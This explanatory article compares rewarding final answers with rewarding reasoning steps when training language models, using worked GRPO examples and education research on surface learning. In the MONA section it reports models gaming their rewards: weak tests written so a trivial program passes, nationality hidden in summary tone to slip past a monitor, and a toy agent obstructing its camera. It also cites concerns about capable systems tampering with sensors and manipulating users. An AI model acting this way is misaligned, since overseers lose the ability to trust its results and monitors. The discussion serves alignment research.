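# Outcome rewards, process rewards and whether models learn concepts or shortcuts

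## Rewarding answers, rewarding steps, and telling a concept from a shortcut

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It learns most of its abilities by predicting huge quantities of existing text. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, each attempt receives a score called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a maths problem, developers have to decide whether to reward the final answer or the steps leading to it. Schoolteachers have long faced much the same decision, and a familiar lesson from education is that rewarding results makes learning shallow.

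The decision matters in a small problem like this one. Mr Bolton has a class of 25 students. Two fifths of them like maths, a third of the rest like science, and everybody else likes history. How many like either maths or history? A careful pupil works out that 10 students like maths, which leaves 15. A third of those, 5, like science and the other 10 like history, so 20 students like either maths or history.

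Here is another solution. Ten students like maths. A third of the remaining 15 is 15, so 15 like science. Subtracting 10 and 15 from 25 leaves 10, who like history. The 10 who like maths and the 10 who like history make 20.

The solution treats a third of 15 as 15 and 25 minus 25 as 10, but the subtraction error happens to cancel the fraction error exactly. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) includes it among the correct answers that small language models produced during training. A teacher who sees only the "20" has to give both solutions full marks.

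That teacher can learn very little from one answer but a good deal more from many, because a method that works only by luck will rarely keep working. If a careless method gets the right number one time in ten, it will do so on five unrelated problems in a row about one time in 100,000. But if a flawed method gives the right answer on every problem of the kind the teacher sets, a hundred more problems of that kind will not expose it.

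Much stronger models also reach right answers despite wrong steps. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard test questions. The models reached the right answer 154 times, and 24 of those solutions, about one in six, contained a false step. The count includes false statements that the answer didn't depend on, so some of the 24 contain only minor slips. The lead author also had to settle disagreements over the labels for 16 of the 24.

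### Where the reward goes

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final result. In its simplest form it is a pass or a fail:

$$R_{\text{outcome}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A *process reward* depends on the steps taken towards the result. For a language model, the steps are the lines of its *reasoning trace*, the text it writes before its answer (many researchers say *chain of thought*). *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) used about the simplest version there is, the share of steps that are right:

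$$R_{\text{process}} = \frac{\text{number of correct steps}}{\text{number of steps}}$$

The two rewards can be combined. The same experiment also included blends, $R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}$, with the weight $\lambda$ set to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1.

Both solutions to the Bolton problem earn an outcome reward of 1. A process reward separates them, but the size of the gap depends on how the steps are marked. If each solution is split into four lines, for maths, science, history and the total, a marker who checks the arithmetic in each line finds two false lines in the lucky solution and gives it 2/4. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had people find the first major mistake and counted every step from there on as wrong, which would give the lucky solution 1/4. A marker who only compared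 the figure in each line with a reference solution would give it 3/4, rejecting the 15 for science but accepting the 10 for history, which is the correct number.

Outcome rewards leave less room for this sort of discretion, which is a good part of their appeal. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) add that these rewards take little compute and need no human marking. They still leave some room for discretion. For example, a checker that compares strings of characters may pass "1/2" and fail "0.5", although the two are the same number.

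Human marking of steps is slow, so developers often train a second model, a *process reward model*, to imitate it. Uesato and colleagues trained theirs on 1,560 solutions that people had marked. To track lucky solutions, they also report a *trace error rate*, the share of correctly answered problems in which the trace contains at least one wrong step. In one example, an answer about face masks states that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reaches the right total. They report this rate separately from the rate of wrong answers because an answer key can be used to filter out bad reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, but not bad reasoning that leads to a right one.

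They also warn that a process reward scores the steps a model writes, which need not match the computation inside the network that produced the answer. A pupil's written working has a similar weakness, because the pupil may have invented it after reaching the answer.

In machine learning, "outcome reward model" often means any model that gives a single score to a whole response. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) uses the term this way. Such a score can reflect quality or human preference as well as correctness. The comparison with marking answers applies only to the narrower sense of the term, in which the score depends only on the final result.

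### How a right answer changes the model

The main way of training with outcome rewards is *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, in which an automatic check scores the model's attempts. The term was introduced with Tülu 3, an open training recipe. Gupta and Joshi credit DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with making the approach popular.

In each round of training, the model writes several attempts at a question, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the attempts differ. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the formula most people now use, sampled 64 attempts per question. A checker then compares each attempt's final answer with an answer key, or runs the program against tests for programming tasks, and gives the attempt a reward of 1 or 0.

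The next move is to compare each attempt with its siblings. The *advantage* of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Training then makes each token in an attempt with a positive advantage slightly more likely in that context, and each token in an attempt with a negative advantage slightly less likely. The size of the advantage determines the size of the change. *DeepSeekMath* caps how much any one round can reward a change in a token's probability, and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. The process then repeats with the next batch of questions. The whole method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO.

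Suppose the model makes four attempts at the Bolton problem. The first is the sound solution and the second is the lucky one. The third is correct until the last line, where it adds 10 and 10 and writes 30. The fourth goes wrong after its first line and answers 15. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) does the same calculation with the rewards in a different order. Each attempt's advantage applies to all its tokens, so the lucky solution's line saying that a third of 15 is 15 gets the same upward push as the sound solution's line saying that it is 5. The three correct lines in the third attempt are pushed down along with its wrong answer.

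If the same four attempts are scored by their share of correct lines, the rewards become 1, 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4, with a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of about 0.28. The sound solution now has an advantage of about +1.34 and the lucky one −0.45, while the attempt that answered 30 rises to +0.45. Whether this is an improvement depends on the goal, since it discourages bad reasoning that reached the right answer but also encourages an attempt that got the answer wrong. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a finer-grained version, in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its step and all later steps, so different parts of one attempt can have different advantages.

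One group of four is not enough to conclude that outcome rewards teach models bad fractions. A model that writes "a third of 15 is 15" will make similar errors on other problems, where nothing cancels them and they earn a negative advantage. *DeepSeekMath* trained on about 144,000 questions. Over that many questions, training reinforces habits that earn reward on average, which an error like this one presumably doesn't. But training can also reinforce a habit that is wrong in general, if it earns reward across the whole training set.

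Two features of the formula bear on this. If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing, so the learning comes from questions the model sometimes gets right. And dividing by the standard deviation makes rare successes count for more. With pass-or-fail rewards, if a fraction $p$ of the attempts succeed, the mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so each success has an advantage of

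$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

The push on a correct answer is 1 when half the attempts succeed and about 7.9 when only one in 64 does. A lone right answer to a hard question therefore gets a very strong push, however the model reached it. Some later versions of the method leave out the standard deviation, which reduces the push for that lone success to just under 1. Either way, as Gupta and Joshi observe, the training amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake.

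### Stars, moons and rules that stop working

Whether a habit earns reward across a whole training set is a question about rules rather than single answers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) provided a good vocabulary for this question before RLVR had a name. Most of its examples are image classifiers that mistook grass for a cow or a hospital's metal token for pneumonia. Its description of what AI systems can do is now out of date, but its definitions have aged much better.

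In their toy example, a small neural network learns to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars are in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons are in the top left or bottom right. The network sorts these pictures almost perfectly and does just as well on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers move the shapes to other places, its performance falls to the level of random guessing, because it had learned to sort by location rather than shape.

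Geirhos and colleagues describe this by narrowing down a set of possible rules. They start with every rule that turns a picture into a verdict, including useless ones, such as answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel, which every picture does. They then keep only the rules that get the training pictures right. Some of these overfit, meaning they work only on those particular pictures. Next, they keep only the rules that also get new pictures right when those pictures come from the same source. For the stars and moons, there are at least three such rules: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. The final set contains the intended solution, which here is to go by shape, because that rule keeps working when the location or size changes.

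A *shortcut* is a rule that succeeds on problems like those in training but fails when some incidental feature changes. It lies inside the third of these nested sets but outside the innermost one. A *concept*, as used here, is a rule that still gives right results when the incidental features change. The term implies nothing about what understanding feels like or whether a machine has any. Telling a concept from a shortcut requires a *transfer test*, a set of problems that differ in form from the practised ones but call for the same concept. Adding more problems from the original source doesn't help, because a shortcut succeeds on those too.

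People decide which features count as incidental. If they had wanted the pictures sorted by location, sorting by shape would have been the mistake. The training pictures fit both rules equally well, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that no network could tell from them which rule its makers intended. They add in a footnote that a network with a different architecture could not have taken this shortcut. So what a model learns depends on the training problems and the model's own properties, such as its architecture, as well as on the reward.

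In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) classify the unsound ways in which a small model trained on outcome rewards reached right answers. They illustrate one category with the fraction 16/64, where striking out the two sixes gives the correct answer, 1/4. Striking out the nines in 19/95 also gives the correct answer, 1/5. A pupil who saw only fractions like these could always get full marks this way, but striking out the threes in 13/36 gives 1/6, which is wrong.

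The lucky solution to the Bolton problem is probably not a shortcut in this sense, because "a third of 15 is 15" does not work on similar problems. It looks more like two mistakes that happened to give the right answer. A model could also write a flawless trace for every training problem and still rely on a feature that all those problems share. Reading the traces reveals faulty steps, but finding that kind of shortcut requires testing the model on problems without the shared feature.

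Geirhos and colleagues were also early among machine-learning researchers in comparing models to students. They imagine Alice, who loves history and has spent weeks absorbed in Hannibal's campaigns, and Bob, who learned the chapter by rote the night before. Bob does better on a multiple-choice exam that asks how many elephants Hannibal had. Educational researchers call his approach surface learning, and he is unlikely to change it as long as it earns him good grades. The remedy Geirhos and colleagues take from education is to replace the multiple-choice exam with essay questions, which Bob's method cannot handle. The equivalent for neural networks is testing on data unlike the training data. Both remedies change the test without grading the learning process itself.

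### Surface and deep readers

The idea of surface learning goes back to a small but influential study from the 1970s. In *Approaches to Learning*, Marton and Säljö describe how they gave 30 students a newspaper article and told them that questions would follow. The article was about a plan to raise university pass rates, and its author argued that any measures should target only the groups of students with low pass rates. The researchers chose it because the language was simple and the reform was in the news, so neither vocabulary nor background knowledge should have held anybody back.

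The students understood the text in four different ways. Some said that the author wanted selective measures, and some that the author wanted different measures for different groups, which is close enough. Others said only that the author wanted measures taken, which gets the argument backwards because the author opposed general measures. The rest said that pass rates differ between groups, and seem to have missed that the author was making an argument.

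Marton and Säljö then went to the interviews, in which each student had described how they went about the reading. Some had tried to memorise the text. One remembered thinking "I've got to hurry", although the instructions set no time limit. Others had looked for the point of the article and asked themselves whether its conclusions followed. Studying to reproduce the material became the *surface approach*, and studying to grasp what it means became the *deep approach*. The numbers lined up almost perfectly:

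| How the student read | Grasped the argument | Missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | 1 | 13 |
| Unclear from the interview | 6 | 1 |
| Deep | 9 | 0 |

The seven students in the middle row gave interviews that were too thin to classify or showed signs of both approaches, and six of them understood the article. If we count all seven as surface readers, 14 of 21 surface readers missed the argument, instead of 13 of 14. Surface reading is then still linked to missing the argument, but much less strongly.

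Another worry, which Marton and Säljö raise themselves, is circularity. The researchers inferred each student's approach from the student's later account, not from watching the student read, which would have shown little. They were also looking in those accounts for differences that would match the differences in understanding. Marton and Säljö reply that later studies found the same link when researchers assessed approach and understanding independently. This reduces the worry about circularity but does not show that the approach caused the understanding, and Marton and Säljö's later attempts to induce deep reading in students went worse than they had hoped.

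A more basic limit is that the study did not vary rewards. All 30 students had the same article and the same instruction, and they still split into surface and deep readers. The study offers terms for shallow learning and a vivid description of it, but no evidence that rewarding results produces it. Svensson, a colleague who analysed the same interviews in a different way, also looked at examination results. In at least some subjects, students who read piecemeal but worked hard did just as well as those who read for meaning, so a teacher could not have told the two groups apart by grades alone.

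Later researchers added a third type, the *strategic approach*, in which students aim for the highest possible grade, pay attention to the assessment criteria and organise their study time accordingly. *The Relationship Between Perceptions of Academic Quality and Approaches to Learning* presents it alongside the other two. Of the three types, the strategic student perhaps most resembles a model in training, because this student's methods depend on what the exam demands.

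Psychologists draw a related distinction between students' goals. A student with a *performance goal* wants to score well or look good by what Boston College's guidance for teachers calls a "normative standard of competence", while a student with a *mastery goal* wants to learn to do the task.

There are roughly three views on whether the classroom lesson that rewarding results makes learning shallow also applies to training language models. Some think it does, because a reward for right answers strengthens any route that reaches them. They expect models to find the shortcuts, and think developers should reward sound steps instead. Others think rewarding answers is enough, because with a reliable checker and sufficiently varied problems, shortcuts no longer earn rewards and models have to learn the concept. The third view is that the choice between rewarding answers and rewarding steps mostly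 matters little, since a pupil can fake working as well as memorise answers. On this view, the important question is whether a learner can satisfy the measure without learning the concept, wherever the reward is attached.

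## The view that rewarding answers teaches shortcuts

People who apply the classroom lesson to language models think that rewarding answers has the same weakness as Bob's multiple-choice exam, and that training makes it worse. A pupil with a lazy method may still have other reasons to understand fractions, such as curiosity or worry that the teacher will ask for an explanation, but the GRPO formula contains only the reward and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. Training also gives a model far more chances to hit on a method that reaches the right answer by luck. A pupil does perhaps a few hundred exercises in a term, while one pass through the training questions in *DeepSeekMath* comes to about 9.2 million attempts.

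### Eight attempts at one problem

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, show the screen on which people marked solutions to this algebra problem. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator. What is the numerator? A sound solution takes four lines:

1. Call the numerator $x$. The denominator is $3x - 7$.
2. $5x = 2(3x - 7)$
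3. $5x = 6x - 14$
4. $x = 14$

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and three of them reach 14. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. The advantages are then

$$\frac{1 - 0.375}{0.484} \approx +1.29 \quad \text{(right)} \qquad \frac{0 - 0.375}{0.484} \approx -0.77 \quad \text{(wrong)}$$

The table compares these with the advantages from a process reward, which here is the share of correct lines. Every line from the first mistake onwards counts as wrong, as in Uesato and colleagues' marking rule.

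| Attempts | What happened | Answer | Advantage from answer | Correct lines | Advantage from lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sound throughout | 14 | +1.29 | 4 of 4 | +1.46 |
| 1 | Sign errors in lines 3 and 4 cancel | 14 | +1.29 | 2 of 4 | −0.34 |
| 1 | Sign error in line 4 only | −14 | −0.77 | 3 of 4 | +0.56 |
| 2 | Sign error in line 3 only | −14 | −0.77 | 2 of 4 | −0.34 |
| 2 | Wrong equation in line 2 | Another number | −0.77 | 1 of 4 | −1.24 |

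The lucky attempt mistakenly writes $5x = 6x + 14$, which should lead to −14, but then drops a minus sign and gets 14. The attempt in the third row makes only the second error. So the outcome reward discourages the attempt with one sign error and encourages the attempt with two. The process reward reverses this. It also gives the lucky attempt the same −0.34 as the two attempts that made only its first error.

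The finer-grained method in *DeepSeekMath* gives each line its own advantage. Of the 32 lines in the eight attempts, 19 are correct. After normalising, a correct line scores about +0.83 and a wrong one −1.21. A line's advantage is the sum of the scores from that line to the end. The lines of the lucky attempt get −0.76, −1.59, −2.42 and −1.21, so the strongest downward push falls on the first sign error. The attempt that slipped only at the end gets +1.27, +0.45, −0.38 and −1.21. Some correct lines still get a downward push because of what follows them, but the result is much closer to how a teacher would mark the work.

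The example makes outcome rewards look worse than they are, though. Three attempts contain the false line $5x = 6x + 14$. One of them succeeded and two failed, so the pushes on that line add up to roughly −0.26, and training makes it slightly less likely. More generally, suppose that $n$ attempts in a group share some habit, that a fraction $q$ of those succeed, and that a fraction $p$ of the whole group succeeds. If the attempts are about equally long, the total push on the habit is

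$$\frac{n\,(q - p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Outcome rewards strengthen a habit when attempts that use it succeed more often than the group as a whole. Attempts with the sign error succeed one time in three, compared with three in eight for the group, so outcome rewards weaken that habit.

Rewarding correct answers can reinforce an unsound method if it succeeds more often than whatever else the model is doing. Suppose that on a certain kind of hard problem, a model succeeds one time in 50 when it works through the problem and one time in ten when it guesses a small whole number. Training will favour guessing. That would reverse if worked attempts came to succeed more than one time in ten, but by then the model may have almost stopped making them.

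However, badly specified process rewards are easier to exploit than outcome rewards, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### Tasks without an answer key

Stuhlmüller and Byun's 2022 essay for Ought, *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, makes a broader argument for supervising steps. Ought was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. The essay proposes building a whole system out of small tasks that people understand and supervising each task directly, rather than only grading lines of working. In an outcome-based system, developers instead tune the whole system until its final results are good.

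The argument begins with tasks whose outcomes nobody can observe in time to use them for training. A developer can easily find out whether a video kept someone watching, but has no such training signal for whether a policy will have worked in 30 years. People do trust some conclusions without having seen the outcome, though. Archaeologists, for example, accept a date for the first stone tools because they can follow the reasoning from the layer of sediment where the tools lay and the traces that the earth's magnetic field left in it.

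Stuhlmüller and Byun use the example of deciding whether to take iron supplements. A sensible process would define the question, search for studies, and check whether each study's participants resemble the person asking, whether it was a randomised trial, and how likely it is to be biased. It would then summarise the studies that pass. A person can demonstrate or correct each of these steps, even though nobody has a correct answer to compare the final advice against.

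The second part concerns systems that exploit the measure of success. Developers cannot write down everything they want, so they reward a stand-in that does not fully separate good results from results that only seem good. This may be harmless while a system is weak. But if tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution is the easiest way to a high score, Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that a sufficiently capable system will eventually do it. They think people could avoid this by choosing each component of a system for reasons they understand, instead of for its effect on the final score.

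Only the second part resembles the classroom lesson. The first part would hold even if outcome rewards taught no shortcuts. It has little bearing on school mathematics, where the answers are known, but it matters when developers move on to problems without answer keys.

Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that tuning the whole system for results will almost always win on any one measure. In computer vision and language processing, this approach had already displaced more structured designs. One reader replied that this may not harm safety, because people who know which outcome a system was tuned for may find its failures easier to predict than those of thousands of lines of human-written code. In that case, the reader argued, people should spend their limited attention on specifying the outcome better. Developers have since adopted RLVR on a large scale, which is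 roughly the trend that Stuhlmüller and Byun feared.

### Two early experiments

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first systematic comparison in the same year, using a model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. To reward answers, they showed the model five worked examples, sampled 96 solutions to each training problem and trained the model on those with the right answer, for up to five rounds. For "process feedback", they trained the model to imitate the worked solutions that people had written for GSM8K, and nobody scored the model's own steps.

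They then tried several ways of choosing a final solution from 96 samples. The simplest was a majority vote. The others weighted the samples by scores from either a process reward model or an outcome reward model, which here was trained only on whether answers were right.

| How they trained the solver | How they chose its solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
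| On its own right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On human worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| On its own right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| On human worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| On human worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| On solutions the outcome reward model preferred | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
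| On human solutions, then steps the process reward model preferred | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

People usually cite the experiment for the result in the first two rows, which differ only in training. The two solvers got almost the same number of answers wrong, but the one trained on answers had faulty steps behind more of its right answers. This second difference is less certain than it looks, because it rests on 200 right answers per model and the two people marking each solution often disagreed. If both markers must find a fault, the rates are 7.9% for the solver trained on answers and 4.8% for the other. If one marker is enough, they are 31.7% and 18.0%. Outcome rewards also needed only an answer of one to four tokens for each question, while a worked solution has hundreds.

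The second, fourth and fifth rows use the same solver and differ only in how they choose among its solutions. Switching from a vote to the outcome reward model cut the rate of faulty steps from 11.4% to 4.4%, although that reward model had not been trained on any marks for steps. Its scores agreed with the human marks on steps more often (85%) than with the right-or-wrong labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. This result counts against the simplest version of the shortcut view, because a model trained only on whether answers were right learned to judge the steps.

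The sixth row, also about training, shows that a solver that had never seen the human solutions had a faulty-step rate of 12.4% when it learned directly from the answer key and 5.5% when it learned from the outcome reward model's preferences. Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising from this. In maths, wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers, so rewarding answers already does much to encourage sound steps. In other tasks, a bad step may raise the score, as when an assistant gets higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

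They also ran something close to a transfer test, using pre-algebra problems from a different collection, MATH. Every model got between 60% and 70% of these wrong, with no clear pattern by type of supervision. If imitating good working had taught the concepts better, models trained that way might have made fewer errors here, although the test may have been too hard to reveal a modest difference.

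Six months later, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI reported a clearer advantage for step labels on the much harder competition problems in MATH. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. The researchers mostly chose solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that had a wrong answer, since labels on those would improve it most. The resulting process reward model estimated the chance that each step was correct and multiplied the estimates to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of about 0.82, and changing one of them to 0.3 lowers the score to 0.25.

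The solver wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the process reward model picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain from step labels over outcome labels at about 8%. The process reward model also did better on 234 questions from recent exams that the solver could not have seen, scoring 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the majority vote. On the calculus, chemistry and physics exams, the outcome reward model did worse than the majority vote.

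All of this concerns choosing among a model's outputs. Lightman and colleagues picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem from a fixed solver, which they deliberately did not train on either reward. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), makes this easy to miss because it opens by describing a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". Researchers have since used both kinds of reward to train solvers directly.

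The experiment isolates the harm that lucky answers do to a reward model. The two large reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison in which the solutions were identical and only the labels varied. The large process reward model judged the steps in place of people. Small reward models did best with a label on each step up to the first mistake, less well with one label per solution, which counted a solution as correct only if all its steps were, and worst with a check of the final answer. The last two methods differ mainly in how they treat right answers with wrong working, so lucky answers explain some of the weakness of answer checking. The rest of the gap between answer checking and step labels comes from not knowing where a solution went wrong.

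Lightman and colleagues think the amount of data explains why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in final answers. In their own smaller comparison, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better when there were many of both.

### What supervising every step might cost

Making an AI system safer can make it less capable, a loss that AI safety researchers call an *alignment tax*. Lightman and colleagues described their result as a negative tax, because step labels are easier for people to check and also led to more right answers. Two months later, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023) that the tax could be huge for much more capable systems, or even "potentially infinite", meaning that such a system might not manage to do anything significant.

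Byrnes was criticising a version of the idea that he had learned from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In this version, the AI thinks for any length of time while cut off from the world, then proposes one action. A person occasionally audits a proposal before anyone carries it out, and developers use the verdict to train only the thinking that led to that proposal. They never use the action's results in training. Byrnes accepts that this would stop developers from accidentally rewarding an AI for small, unnoticed grabs at power. But he objects that an AI trained this way has no incentive to make its project work, and learns to propose whatever will look best to the auditor at that moment.

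He gives three reasons to expect poor work from such a system. First, the auditor lacks context. An AI designing an aeroplane might propose emailing the bolt supplier to ask what temperature the factory tempers its steel at. That may be the right thing to do, but to reward it the auditor would have to distinguish it from a million similar proposals that lead nowhere, which could mean redoing much of the project. Second, the auditor can't see what information the AI already has. If the AI proposes buying a $225 standard on laser safety to settle a question, the auditor can't tell whether it already has the answer. Third, the method rules out good actions whose reasons people can't follow. Byrnes mentions Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later saw that it was brilliant.

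Byrnes's objection assumes an AI that learns by trial and error much as a human brain does, and he says it may not apply to language models. He also allows that the tax might be zero or negative for 2023 systems, which is consistent with what Lightman and colleagues found.

The most developed reply comes from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method, *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. When Byrnes asked, under a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, whether this was the idea he had criticised, one of its authors said yes. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a$ with the highest total of present and expected future rewards, with later rewards often discounted by a factor $\gamma$. MONA looks only at the current step:

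$$\text{ordinary: } \; r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i} r_j\Big] \qquad\quad \text{MONA: } \; r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The model can still learn long plans, but only if their steps look promising to the overseer in advance.

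In Farquhar and colleagues' first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The model earned one reward for writing valid and correct tests and another for writing a program that passed them. If the problem is to decide whether a triangle is isosceles, ten tests that all use isosceles triangles are valid and correct, but a program that always answers "true" passes every one. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to use tricks like this. Its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA the rewards were the same, but the reward for the program no longer influenced how the model wrote its tests. The measured reward was lower and the programs were better. The setting was somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer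 so that it would have something to learn.

The experiment suggests that rewarding steps is not enough by itself. Under ordinary training the model already had a reward for its first step, but it still cheated, because writing weak tests earned that reward and made the later one easier to earn. In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its summaries alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this. Under MONA the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality. But the hidden signal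 came back when the researchers based the approval on decisions that a frozen copy of the model went on to make, so approval prevented the problem only while it was independent of results.

Farquhar and colleagues give two theorems about how well a system trained with MONA can perform. If the overseer's approval equals the true future value of each action under the best possible plan, MONA produces the best possible behaviour. If it equals the future value under some expert's way of working, the system does at least as well as the expert, because at every step it can choose a better action than the expert would have. The theorems rebut the charge that such a system could never do anything useful, but they don't resolve the aeroplane example. Both assume that the overseer's estimates are accurate, and Byrnes's point was that an auditor without the context would not have accurate estimates.

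A third experiment is relevant to that gap, although it used only a toy world. A program had to push one block into a hole in front of a camera, and could cheat by obstructing the camera and pushing in two blocks. When approval was accurate, the program only needed to plan one step ahead to behave well. When approval was noisier, it had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but planning further ahead made cheating more likely. An overseer with poor judgement therefore has to give up some performance or some safety.

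Farquhar and colleagues concede that a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to reach with MONA. They think giving up such moves makes sense when developers cannot trust their measure of success, but less sense in Go, where the rules define winning exactly. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that simply lists the expected output for each test. For the systems of early 2025, they advised against using MONA and preferred to watch for cheating and correct the reward when they found it.

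## The view that rewarding answers is enough

People who think that rewarding answers is enough can accept that marks make some pupils learn badly. They claim that pupils do this for reasons that don't apply to models.

### How a pupil differs from a model

Bob learned his chapter by rote because that took less work than understanding it. An outcome reward gives a model no such incentive to save work. A trace of 10,000 tokens gets the same reward as a trace of 100 if both end in the right answer, so if checking each line twice raises the chance of success, training makes checking more common. Developers can restore the incentive by penalising long traces to save computing costs. Models can also learn shortcuts without any incentive to save work, as the network that sorted stars from moons by location did.

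Pupils also work through few problems. If a careless method fails on 5% of word problems, a pupil who does 20 has about a 36% chance of never meeting one where it fails. At the same rate, it would fail on about 7,200 of the 144,000 questions used in *DeepSeekMath*.

Rewards can also weaken a pupil's existing interest in a task. Psychologists call this crowding out *intrinsic motivation*, the wish to do a task for its own sake. According to the view that rewarding answers is enough, a model has no such interest to weaken, although whether models have anything like motives is a separate question.

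Unlike a pupil with fractions homework, who is usually still learning what a fraction is, a language model has trained on a vast number of worked solutions before it receives its first reward. The rewards may therefore only need to make its better methods more common.

### A shortcut that works on 95% of problems

The claim about numbers is the easiest to test on paper, for example with 1,000 word problems that contain the word "left". In 950 of them, subtracting one number from the other would give the right answer, as in "Ann had 8 marbles and gave away 3. How many does she have left?" Subtracting would give the wrong answer in the other 50, as in "Ann gave away 3 marbles and has 5 left. How many did she start with?" The answer is 8, but subtracting gives 2.

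Suppose that in half its attempts a model subtracts whenever it sees "left", and makes no slips in doing so. In the other half it works out what happened to the marbles, which gives the right answer with probability $c$. To keep the sums simple, let the advantage be the reward minus the group's mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. On each of the 950 problems the mean is $(1+c)/2$, so an attempt that uses the shortcut has an advantage of $(1-c)/2$. On each of the 50 the mean is $c/2$ and the shortcut's advantage is $-c/2$. Over all 1,000 problems, the push on the shortcut adds up to

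$$950 \cdot \frac{1-c}{2} - 50 \cdot \frac{c}{2} = 500\,(0.95 - c)$$

| Success rate of the sound method | Push on the shortcut from the 950 | Push from the 50 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +95 | −20 | +75 |
| 95% | +23.75 | −23.75 | 0 |
| 99% | +4.75 | −24.75 | −20 |

Averaging removes the shortcut only if the sound method succeeds more than 95% of the time. If it succeeds 99% of the time, the two methods do almost equally well on the 950 problems where the shortcut works, and most of the learning comes from the 50 where it fails. If the sound method succeeds only 80% of the time, training strengthens the shortcut, because the shortcut gets more answers right. More attempts make that result more certain, because they average out luck, and the shortcut's higher success rate isn't due to luck.

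Dividing by the standard deviation slightly raises the success rate the sound method needs, because it makes the update larger when only one or two attempts in a group fail. With eight attempts by each method at every problem, the required rate is slightly more than 97%.

The sound method may improve enough during training to pass the threshold, and the model then starts to use the shortcut less. But if the model has stopped using the sound method by then, every attempt at the 50 fails equally and the model learns nothing from them.

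Averaging also can't remove a shortcut that works on all 1,000 problems. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes a general limit that, without step labels, a learner can detect a bad step only if it changes how often attempts succeed. A model might also learn to subtract unless the question asks about the beginning of the story. That rule would earn full marks here without much grasp of addition and subtraction.

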